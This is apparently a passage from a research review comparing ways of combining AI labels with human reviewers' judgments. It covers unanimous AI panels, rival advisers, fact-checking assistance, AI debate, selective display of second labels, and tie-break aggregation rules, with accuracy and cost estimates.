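Informational conformity is the more plausible explanation, and it is often sensible. When three independent AIs that are each right 70% of the time agree, they are right 93% of the time, so a reviewer who disagrees should usually defer to them. A unanimous panel can therefore lead reviewers to accept correct suggestions that they would reject if they saw a dissenting label.

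People also defer to AIs that agree because of a shared weakness. Suppose three AIs, each 70% accurate overall, share a weakness that leads them to the same wrong label on 150 of 1,000 items, and they err independently on the other 850. They will agree on about 630 items and be wrong on about 155 of those, so a unanimous label is right only 75% of the time. A reviewer who sees only the three labels can't tell this panel from one whose errors are all independent. In the income task, people whose first answer was right gave it up 79% of the time when a unanimous panel was wrong, compared with 51% when a single AI was wrong.

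Tsuchiya and Baba warn that, because AIs are easy to copy, someone could use many of them to create an "artificial majority" and steer people's decisions. They recommend showing minority opinions as well as the consensus. The table above suggests that this would also lead people to accept fewer correct suggestions, at least when the majority is usually right.

### A rival AI in numerical forecasts

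A second adviser could reduce the influence of the first, or of the reviewer's own opinion. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, measured both effects in a forecasting game that 69 people played as part of a university course. Playing city managers, they forecast figures such as the number of applications to a grant program, then saw advice and could revise their forecasts. The researchers had fixed all the recommendations in advance, but presented them as coming from an "enterprise AI" (described as the city's own system), a "personal AI" (described as an outside assistant) or a human expert.

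They then calculated which weighted average of the first forecast and the advice came closest to people's final forecasts.

| Advice shown | Weight on own forecast | Weight on enterprise AI | Weight on personal AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.35 | 0.65 | – |
| Personal AI | 0.45 | – | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

When the personal AI appeared beside the enterprise AI, the weight on the enterprise AI fell from 0.65 to 0.37. The weight on people's own forecasts stayed at 0.35, so the personal AI seems to have reduced only the enterprise AI's influence.

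These estimates are rough. Each row uses two rounds per person, and the 95% interval for the 0.65 runs from 0.42 to 0.79. Everyone did the same tasks in the same order, so the drop could partly reflect easier tasks or more practice. Averaging how far each person moved toward the advice gives the enterprise AI a weight of only 0.38 when shown alone. The 0.65 is higher partly because its calculation gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast.

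### From forecasts to labels

Forecasts can show when people move part of the way toward advice, which labels can hide. For example, a reviewer might think there is a 30% chance that a post is hateful, and label a post "hateful" whenever the chance is above 50%. An AI estimates 90%. With the weights for a single AI, the reviewer ends up at 69% and accepts the AI's label. If a second AI estimates 20%, the three weights give 49%, and the reviewer rejects the first AI's label. If the second AI estimates 25%, the result is 51%, and the reviewer accepts it. The same loss of influence for the first AI can therefore change a label or leave it unchanged, depending on how close the reviewer was to the threshold.

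If the second AI also gives 90%, the reviewer ends up at 69%, the same as with one AI. Under these weights, a matching opinion would have no effect, but a conflicting one could overturn the label, much as in the first film-review experiment. However, Tsuchiya and Baba found that unanimous panels increased acceptance, so the similarity to the film-review experiment may be a coincidence.

The weights can't show whether people used good advice more than bad advice. A person who always gives an AI a weight of 0.37 relies on it equally whether its advice is nearly right or far off. To estimate over-reliance and correct acceptance, a study needs labels that are clearly right or wrong.

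The forecasting game also tested whether one adviser can cancel out a rival's error. If the true figure was 500 and the personal AI's forecast was 560, the enterprise AI's forecast was set to 440, so the two averaged 500. People's average error was 24.9 with this adjustment and 30.3 without it, but the difference could be due to chance. Some error remained because people didn't weight the two AIs equally and kept using their own forecasts. The adjustment requires knowing the true figure in advance, and it has no direct equivalent for labels, because opposite errors can't average out to the right category.

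### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested a wider range of assistance, including arguments for opposite answers. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked people to judge whether single sentences from a chatbot's replies were accurate. One sentence claimed that phosphorus and nitrogen "act as fertilizers for algae". Three trained fact-checkers had rated each of the 1,918 sentences to establish the right answer.

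The AI assisting them was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 language model, with further training for this task. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and judged whether the sentence was accurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and used the most common judgment among the rest as the AI's label. Its confidence was the percentage of these remaining answers that gave that judgment.

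The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while people recruited through Prolific were right on 75.1% without help. Taking the majority of several people's ratings raised their accuracy to 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time.

Jain and colleagues therefore used the AI's label for the other 1,638 sentences, where it was right about 92% of the time, and the human majority label for the remaining 280. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. They chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

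The AI's accuracy on the 280 sentences is also below 66%, the break-even point in the film-review experiment. An extra opinion that made people more skeptical might therefore help on those sentences, but probably not on the full set.

### Nine kinds of assistance

For the next experiment, Jain and colleagues divided people from the same pool into ten groups. One worked without help, and each of the others saw different parts of the AI's output:

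- Search results alone.
- Search results with selected quotations as evidence.
- The AI's judgment, with or without its confidence.
- Evidence and reasoning without an overall judgment, with or without the AI's confidence.
- Evidence, reasoning and a judgment, with or without the AI's confidence.
- A "debate", in which one set of evidence and reasoning led to the judgment "accurate" and another to "inaccurate".

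The researchers report some results as changes in log-odds. The next table converts these to percentages for the 280 low-confidence sentences. The remaining values are estimates based on the groups' overall accuracy, so most figures are approximate. Accuracy when the AI was right corresponds to correct acceptance. Accuracy when it was wrong corresponds to one minus over-reliance, except that a few "can't tell" answers also counted as errors.

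| What people saw | Overall accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67% | 71% | 61% |
| Search results | 69% | 71–73% | 61–65% |
| Search results and evidence | 73% | 79–81% | 61–65% |
| Judgment alone, or evidence and reasoning without a judgment | 69–71% | 77–83% | 53–57% |
| Judgment and confidence | 68% | 78% | 53% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgment | 70% | 88% | 42% |
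| The same, with confidence | 69–71% | 84–87% | 46% |
| Debate | 65% | 69% | 58% |

Only search results with evidence raised overall accuracy significantly above the 67.3% that people achieved without help (*p* = 0.023). (A caption in the paper gives 69.3% for the unassisted group, but the regression results fit 67.3%.) Jain and colleagues define over-reliance as doing worse than unassisted people on the sentences the AI got wrong. By that definition, over-reliance was significant in three groups, all of which saw the AI's judgment with its confidence, its reasoning or both.

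Reading time might explain the over-reliance in the film-review experiments, but it can't explain it here. Jain and colleagues paid people by the hour and asked them to put quality before quantity. People spent about two and a half minutes on each sentence in the first experiment, which gave them no assistance, and they took even longer with assistance.

### One judgment or two opposing ones

When people saw one AI judgment with evidence and reasoning, they accepted about 88% of the AI's right labels and 58% of its wrong ones. Without help, their own answers would have matched 71% of the right labels and 39% of the wrong ones. Their ability to tell right labels from wrong ones, measured by *d*′, rose only slightly, from about 0.9 to 1.0, so most of the change came from people accepting labels more readily, whether right or wrong.

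Over-reliance was about 42% with two opposing judgments, compared with 58% with one, but correct acceptance was also lower, at about 69% compared with 88%. This is the same tradeoff as with second labels, but less favorable. By these estimates, replacing one judgment with two would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 46% of the time, compared with 66% for a second label in the film-review experiment. The 46% is very uncertain because the five-point difference in overall accuracy between the two groups is small enough to be due to chance.

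People in the debate group did about as well as people with no help. One reason may be that the debate concealed which answer the AI favored. Both sides came with evidence and a judgment, so people had no single suggested label to accept and had to decide for themselves after reading twice as much text. Jain and colleagues suggest that the length may have made people ignore the arguments. They also note that they hadn't trained the AI to argue for both sides. A better debate might make the right side more convincing, which would help people tell correct labels from incorrect ones rather than just cancel the AI's influence.

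Another experiment was more favorable to debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after either a debate between AIs or a conversation with one AI that argued a single side. Among people with mainstream views on COVID-19, about 64% of judgments were right at the start in both conditions. After a debate, 8.6% of all judgments had gone from right to wrong, or roughly one in seven of the initially right answers. After the one-sided conversation, 22.9% had, or more than one in three of the initially right answers. Among skeptics, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with one side, but the difference between these gains could be due to chance.

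These figures support the idea that an opposing argument protects people from a misleading one. They don't show whether debate also made people less likely to accept a correct argument, because the changes from right to wrong only include people who already had the right answer and didn't need correcting.

### Evidence without a judgment

People who saw search results and evidence, but not the AI's label, matched about 80% of the AI's correct labels, nine points more than unassisted people would have, and did no worse than unassisted people when the AI was wrong. Their *d*′ was about 1.2, the highest of any group whose value can be estimated. Without the label, they had to work out what the quotations implied. The AI could still have found a useful source when its conclusion was wrong.

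Search results alone brought little benefit, although people who saw them spent longer on each sentence than any other group, so selecting relevant quotations seems to have mattered. The quotations are the clearest case in these experiments of extra material that raised correct acceptance without raising over-reliance, but the benefit depends on the task. A web page can settle whether a chemical feeds algae, but an AI helping someone decide whether a film review is positive may have little to quote except the review itself.

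The benefit also disappeared when Jain and colleagues tested people with more practice. Unassisted accuracy on the low-confidence sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, and evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing the full output, with judgment and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0% (*p* = 0.004). The paper's highest figure for the combined system, 91.3% with evidence, may also partly reflect practice because, as the researchers acknowledge, that test was open to all previous participants.

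Paying for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. Some groups could double their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right, a much larger incentive than in the film-review or emissions experiments. Unassisted people did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), but overall accuracy did not rise significantly. People who saw a judgment with evidence and reasoning still over-relied on it.

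## Showing the second label on request, or combining labels without showing them

In the first two film-review experiments, second labels often contradicted correct AI labels, and participants then rejected many of those correct labels. Hiding the second label exactly when the AI is right would require knowing the answer. But reviewers or the labeling software may be able to guess which AI labels are doubtful and use a second label only for those. An organization can also collect the labels separately and combine them by a rule, so that nobody is influenced by seeing another label.

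### Letting reviewers ask

In their third experiment, Lu and colleagues gave 336 new Mechanical Turk workers the same film reviews with the same AI labels. A control group again saw only the AI's labels. The other two groups could click a "Request" button to see another worker's label, which came from the high-agreement workers in one group and the low-agreement workers in the other.

Only 31 people in the high-agreement group (34%) and 44 in the low-agreement group (39%) clicked to see a second label on at least one of the 20 film reviews.

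Across all participants, under-reliance was still higher in the two groups with the button than in the control group (*d* = 0.12 and 0.16). Over-reliance looked lower, but neither it nor accuracy differed significantly between the groups. These tests again treat every decision as independent. Adjusting for stable differences between people, as earlier, would mean the rise in under-reliance in the high-agreement group was no longer significant.

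Comparing whole groups is the fairest test because people were randomly assigned to get the button. But many people with the button never saw a second label, so Lu and colleagues also looked at those who had asked for at least one. These people had less education and less programming knowledge than those who never asked, so comparing them directly with the control group is misleading.

Lu and colleagues used propensity score matching to address this. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each person was to be in the high-agreement group rather than the control group, based on age, gender, education, programming knowledge, score on a short reasoning test and other details. For each of the 31 people who had asked, they then chose the control participant with the closest estimate. The same control participant could be in several pairs. The paired people were similar on the recorded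 characteristics.

| | Matched control participants | People who asked for a high-agreement label |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 61% | 47% |
| Under-reliance | about 21% | about 20% |
| Accuracy | 69% | 73% |

Lu and colleagues report that over-reliance fell significantly (*p* = 0.009) and that under-reliance did not rise significantly. The gain in accuracy was not significant. The under-reliance figures in the table can be derived from the other two rows.

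The 44 people who had asked for low-agreement labels also accepted fewer of the AI's wrong labels than their matches did (*p* = 0.003), but they rejected more of its right ones (*p* = 0.003). Their accuracy did not change significantly.

### Why the favorable result is tentative

The 31 people accepted fewer errors without accepting fewer correct suggestions. Lu and colleagues suggest that this was partly because people asked for the second label more often when the AI was wrong. The difference was small, since they asked on 51% of the items the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. On average, each person asked for nine or ten second labels. The AI was wrong on about 27% of the items they chose, compared with 25% of all items, so choosing at random would have been almost as good at picking out the AI's errors.

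The second labels also can't easily account for the whole fall in over-reliance. The high-agreement workers contradicted about 40% of the AI's wrong labels, so people who requested a second label for about half of those items would have seen a contradiction on about 20% of them. If they would otherwise have accepted 61% of the contradicted labels, like their matches, and every contradiction had changed their minds, over-reliance would have fallen by about 12 points, less than the reported 14. Chance may explain the rest, or the people who requested second labels may have been more careful to begin with.

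Matching can't rule out the second possibility. It balances the groups only on what the researchers recorded, and people who ask for another opinion may differ from those who don't in motivation or in how much they doubt the AI. The control group had no button, so nobody knows which of its members would have used one. An experiment could solve this by giving everyone the button and granting a random half of the requests.

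The sample was also small, with 31 people making 155 decisions about wrong labels. The reported standard deviations are those of single yes-or-no decisions, which suggests that the test again treated each decision as independent. If we allow for stable differences between people as before, the margin of error is about 15 points for the 14-point fall and about 10 points for the change in under-reliance. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a six-point rise in under-reliance like the one in Experiment 1.

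Under-reliance rose in the high-agreement group as a whole but hardly changed among those who asked for the second label. Most of the rise therefore seems to have come from the 60 or so people who never clicked the button and saw the same labels as the control group. Seeing the button may have made them think the AI's labels needed checking, or the groups may have differed by chance.

A request button also helps only if the reviewers who need the second label ask for it. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people's requests for AI advice were related to what they believed the AI could do. People who often used generative AI in daily life relied on the advice more once they had it but were no more likely to ask for it. If the same holds for second labels, the reviewers who most need a check on the AI may not request one.

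### Letting the software choose

Lu and colleagues suggest that the software could show a second label only when the AI's confidence is low. Their first experiment gives a rough idea of what this would achieve. Suppose an AI labels 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. Its confidence is high for 800 posts, of which it labels 780 correctly, and low for the other 200, of which it labels 120 correctly.

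If reviewers reacted as they did to high-agreement labels in Experiment 1, showing a second label on all 1,000 posts would lose about 43 correct final labels. Showing it on only the 200 uncertain posts would gain about two. The AI is right on 60% of those posts, just below the break-even point, so gains and losses nearly cancel. Selective display would avoid almost all of the harm, but the organization would pay for 200 second labels and gain very little accuracy.

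Under this design, reviewers might also grow suspicious before they have read either label, because a second label appears only on doubtful items. The AI's 20 confident errors would get no second label.

*Just how sure are you?* (2026) proposes the opposite rule for clinicians, which makes sense because the roles are reversed. The clinician makes the main decision and the AI gives the second opinion, which the software would show only when the AI is confident. Showing uncertain suggestions would add to the clinician's work, since somebody has to check each one. The paper calculates how precise such a system's advice would be but does not test how clinicians would respond to it.

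Lu and colleagues also propose showing the majority opinion of several people instead of one person's label. If the pilot workers, who were right 64% of the time, made errors independently of each other and the AI, one worker would contradict 36% of the AI's right labels and 64% of its wrong ones. A majority of three would contradict 30% and 70%, and a majority of five 25% and 75%. But the organization would need five human labels for each item to reach 75% accuracy, which only matches the AI in the experiment. If the workers tended to make the same errors, the improvement would be smaller.

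### Deciding which items need a person

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested a more systematic way to decide what reviewers should see. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the radiology experiment. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false, and the AI gave a probability that each statement was true. There was no second label, but the results are relevant to selective display because the researchers studied which items a person should handle and how much of the AI's assessment that person should see.

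The AI's probabilities were calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true. Someone who followed the AI would be right about 70% of the time when answering "true" to those statements or "false" to statements it rated 30% likely. In general, if the AI's probability is *x*, following it gives an accuracy of *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger.

The economists compared the AI's own accuracy with *V*(*x*), the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see the probability *x*. The AI should decide alone if *V*(*x*) is lower than its own accuracy, and a person should decide if *V*(*x*) is higher.

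They call *V* a "sufficient statistic" because, if people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, a designer doesn't need to know anything else about the reviewers, such as their biases or how hard they work. Under that assumption, it doesn't matter how the AI words the information, or whether "70%" is a single estimate or an average of statements rated 50% and 90%. A designer can then use *V* and the distribution of the AI's probabilities to predict the accuracy of untested designs.

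To measure *V*, they recruited 1,501 people through Prolific in July 2024. Each participant judged 30 statements with the help of probabilities from GPT-4o, then a leading model. Participants could search the web, learned the right answer after each statement, and earned 35 cents for each correct classification plus a chance of winning $20. They took 47 seconds per statement on average.

When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed the AI.

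The estimates also showed that people should see the AI's exact probability on any statement they judge. People were right on about 73% of statements when the AI gave a probability of 24% and about 79% when it gave 81%, an average of 76%. If the software showed them only the average of the two probabilities, about 52%, they would be right on about 63%. Hiding the differences between statements lowers accuracy because *V* is convex, meaning that its curve bends upward.

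### Five designs for fact-checking

In September 2024, the economists tested five designs on new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under every design. The table gives the results from the August 2026 version of the paper. The AI alone was right on 73.3% of the statements.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
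| AI decides when confident; people judge the rest without seeing individual probabilities | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People judge everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People judge everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People judge everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Accuracy was 2.6 points higher when the AI decided the statements it was confident about than when people judged every statement with its help. For the remaining statements, showing people the AI's probability made almost no difference (*p* = 0.44). The DeepMind fact-checking study divided its items by AI confidence in a similar way.

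The division also saved time. When people judged everything with the AI's help, they spent about 45 seconds per statement. Averaged over all statements, including those the AI decided, they spent about 20 seconds with the first design in the table and about 16 with the second.

The predictions were close, but people working without the AI did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI found easy were also somewhat easier for people. This overlap matters when software shows a human second label only on items where the AI is unsure. If people also find those items hard, the human label will be less reliable there.

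Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the highest accuracy a statistical rule could reach by combining each participant's probability with the AI's. This was 75.3%, hardly better than the 74.9% from dividing the statements between participants and the AI. However, participants had seen the AI's probability before giving their own, so the result doesn't directly test combining judgments made separately.

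People made poor use of the AI mainly because they trusted their own research too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's tendency to give the AI too little weight would raise it by only 0.1 points. Radiologists had instead given reasonable weight to their own opinions and far too little to the AI's, so a design that works with crowd workers may fail with professionals.

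### The same calculation with a better AI

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web search, it was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. The best design would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but accuracy would be only about 0.4 points higher than if the AI decided everything. Having people judge every statement with the AI's help would lower accuracy to 83.0%.

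These predictions are based on how people responded to GPT-4o in 2024. They assume that people would do as well on the statements that Sol finds uncertain as on the ones GPT-4o found uncertain. That is doubtful, because the statements that a better AI still finds uncertain are harder. The economists checked 20 of the statements that Sol supposedly got wrong, and found that in 12 the official answer was wrong or ambiguous. If this share held for all its apparent errors, Sol would be wrong on only about 5% of the statements, and people would have even less room to improve on its accuracy.

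### Combining labels that nobody has seen

Under aggregation, each person labels the item without seeing anyone else's label. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a simple rule of this kind, the hybrid confirmation tree. One person and the AI label an item separately. If they agree, that label is final. If they disagree, a second person labels it to break the tie.

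Suppose the AI labels a film review "positive" and the first person labels it "negative". A second person, who sees neither label, then reads the review and chooses "positive", which becomes the final label. With two possible labels, this method always gives the same result as a majority vote of the AI and two people, but it needs the second person only when the first disagrees with the AI.

If the AI is right on a share *a* of the items, each person is right on a share *h*, and all errors are independent, then

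accuracy = *ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *ah*(1 − *h*).

The first term covers items that the first person and the AI both label correctly. The other two cover items on which they disagree and the second person chooses the correct label.

In the film-review experiments, the AI was right 75% of the time and the pilot workers 64%. Out of 100 reviews, the AI and the first worker would both be right on 48 and both wrong on 9. They would disagree on the other 43, with the AI right on 27 and the worker on 16. The second worker would settle 64% of the 43 disagreements correctly, or between 27 and 28. Overall accuracy would be about 76%, barely better than the AI alone.

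The formula implies that the rule beats the AI alone only if the AI's odds of being right are lower than the square of a person's odds. If people are right 64% of the time, their odds are 1.8 to 1, and the square is about 3.2 to 1, so the AI must be less than 76% accurate. If people are right 75% of the time, the rule can improve on an AI that is up to 90% accurate. To improve on an AI that is right 95% of the time, people would have to be right more than 81% of the time.

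### Aggregation compared with AI advice

Berger and colleagues simulated the rule using ten datasets from earlier experiments, in which some people had labeled items alone and some had seen an AI's advice. They formed every possible pair of a first person and a tie-breaker from the unaided answers, then calculated what the rule would have produced. The data contain more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that include diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes, classifying beer reviews and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again.

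The rule was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled estimate of the gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3). More than half of the items come from the rearrest data, where the gain was 5.8 points. The unweighted average of the ten gains is 3.4 points. The interval for the gain included zero in four datasets.

The gain came from how the rule settles disagreements. Across the datasets, the first person and the AI disagreed on about a third of items, and the AI was usually right. The next table shows the reported rates as counts per 1,000 items.

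| Disagreements per 1,000 items | Final answer right with AI advice | Final answer right with a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: 210 | 71 | 149 |
| AI wrong: 130 | 104 | 61 |
| All: 340 | 175 | 210 |

People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while a tie-breaker, who had no earlier answer to defend, chose the AI's correct label 71% of the time. People's confidence in their first answer may explain part of this reluctance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds of adopting an AI's conflicting recommendation by about 42%, although people were right only 37% of the time before they saw the AI.

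When the AI was wrong, people who had the right answer kept it 80% of the time after seeing the AI's advice, but tie-breakers rejected the AI's label only 47% of the time. The tie-breakers' errors were evidently correlated with the AI's.

Aggregation therefore makes the opposite tradeoff to displaying a second label. Compared with AI advice, it preserved more correct suggestions but let through more AI errors, raising accuracy by 10.4 points on items the AI got right and lowering it by 11.9 points on items the AI got wrong. If these effects stayed the same, aggregation would be more accurate than advice whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time, whereas a second label helped only when the AI was right less than 66% of the time. An organization that mainly wants to keep the AI's mistakes out of its training data might still prefer advice, even though more of its final labels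 would be wrong.

### Where the rule fails

Four of the datasets included versions in which the AI also explained its advice or gave other supporting information. Berger and colleagues compared the rule with 16 such versions. The rule did clearly better than 11 of them, about as well as two and worse than three.

All three losses came from a task in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. Unaided people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87% of the time. By the formula, the rule would reach only about 70%, because the second person, who breaks ties, is nearly guessing and so overrules many of the AI's correct labels. People who saw the AI's label on its own still did 6.7 points worse than the rule, because they often ignored it. When the software also told them in one sentence how accurate the AI was, they did 6.0 points better than the rule, without a second person.

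The result also depends on who breaks the tie. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, Berger and colleagues sorted people into thirds by their unaided accuracy. With a tie-breaker from the best third, the rule beat advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on the first person's skill. With one from the weakest third, it did 1 to 3.3 points worse than advice. An organization with a few experts should therefore reserve them for settling disagreements.

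The rule looks even better against an all-human majority vote. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) analyzed six datasets and found the rule up to 10 points more accurate, with 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. But Berger and colleagues compared it with people who saw only the AI's advice. Nobody has yet tested it against reviewers who see the AI's label and a second label together.

### What each design costs

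Combining labels without showing them doesn't save time the way suggested labels do. Under the tie-break rule, a person has to label every item from scratch, and a second person has to do so for 20% to 49% of items.

Suppose labeling an item from scratch takes 20 seconds and checking a suggested label takes 10. For 1,000 items, one reviewer who sees only the AI's labels needs 2.8 hours. The tie-break rule takes 7.5 hours if people disagree with the AI on 35% of items. Showing reviewers a human second label on every item takes at least 8.3 hours, because one person has to produce all the second labels and another has to check the results. An organization that already pays for human second labels could therefore switch to the tie-break rule at little or no extra cost.

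A second label from another AI costs far less than one from a person, and the rule no longer has this advantage. Letting the AI decide the items it is confident about also costs little, but it requires a set of items with known answers to check that the AI's confidence is calibrated.

Designs that consult the AI only after the person has tried alone take extra time. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) simulates someone who first works on every case alone and turns to the AI only when unsure. The results improved as the strengths of the person and the AI became more complementary, but the simulation doesn't account for the extra time. The paper also argues that using AI this way makes a decision easier to justify afterward, since the person can say that the AI was only a second opinion.

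Aggregation makes it harder to say who is responsible for a wrong label. The two people don't see each other's labels or the AI's, and the first person may not know whether their label became the final one. Berger and colleagues argue that a person still approves every final choice, and at least one person did always choose the winning label. But a reviewer who sees the evidence and makes the decision is easier to hold responsible. When the AI decides alone, no person has looked at the item, so responsibility falls on whoever set the confidence threshold for letting it do so.

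An organization could make the tie-breaker responsible for disputed items, a role that would suit an experienced employee. The tie-breaker would still not check items on which the AI and the first person agree. In the film-review example, they would agree on the wrong label for 9 items in every 100.
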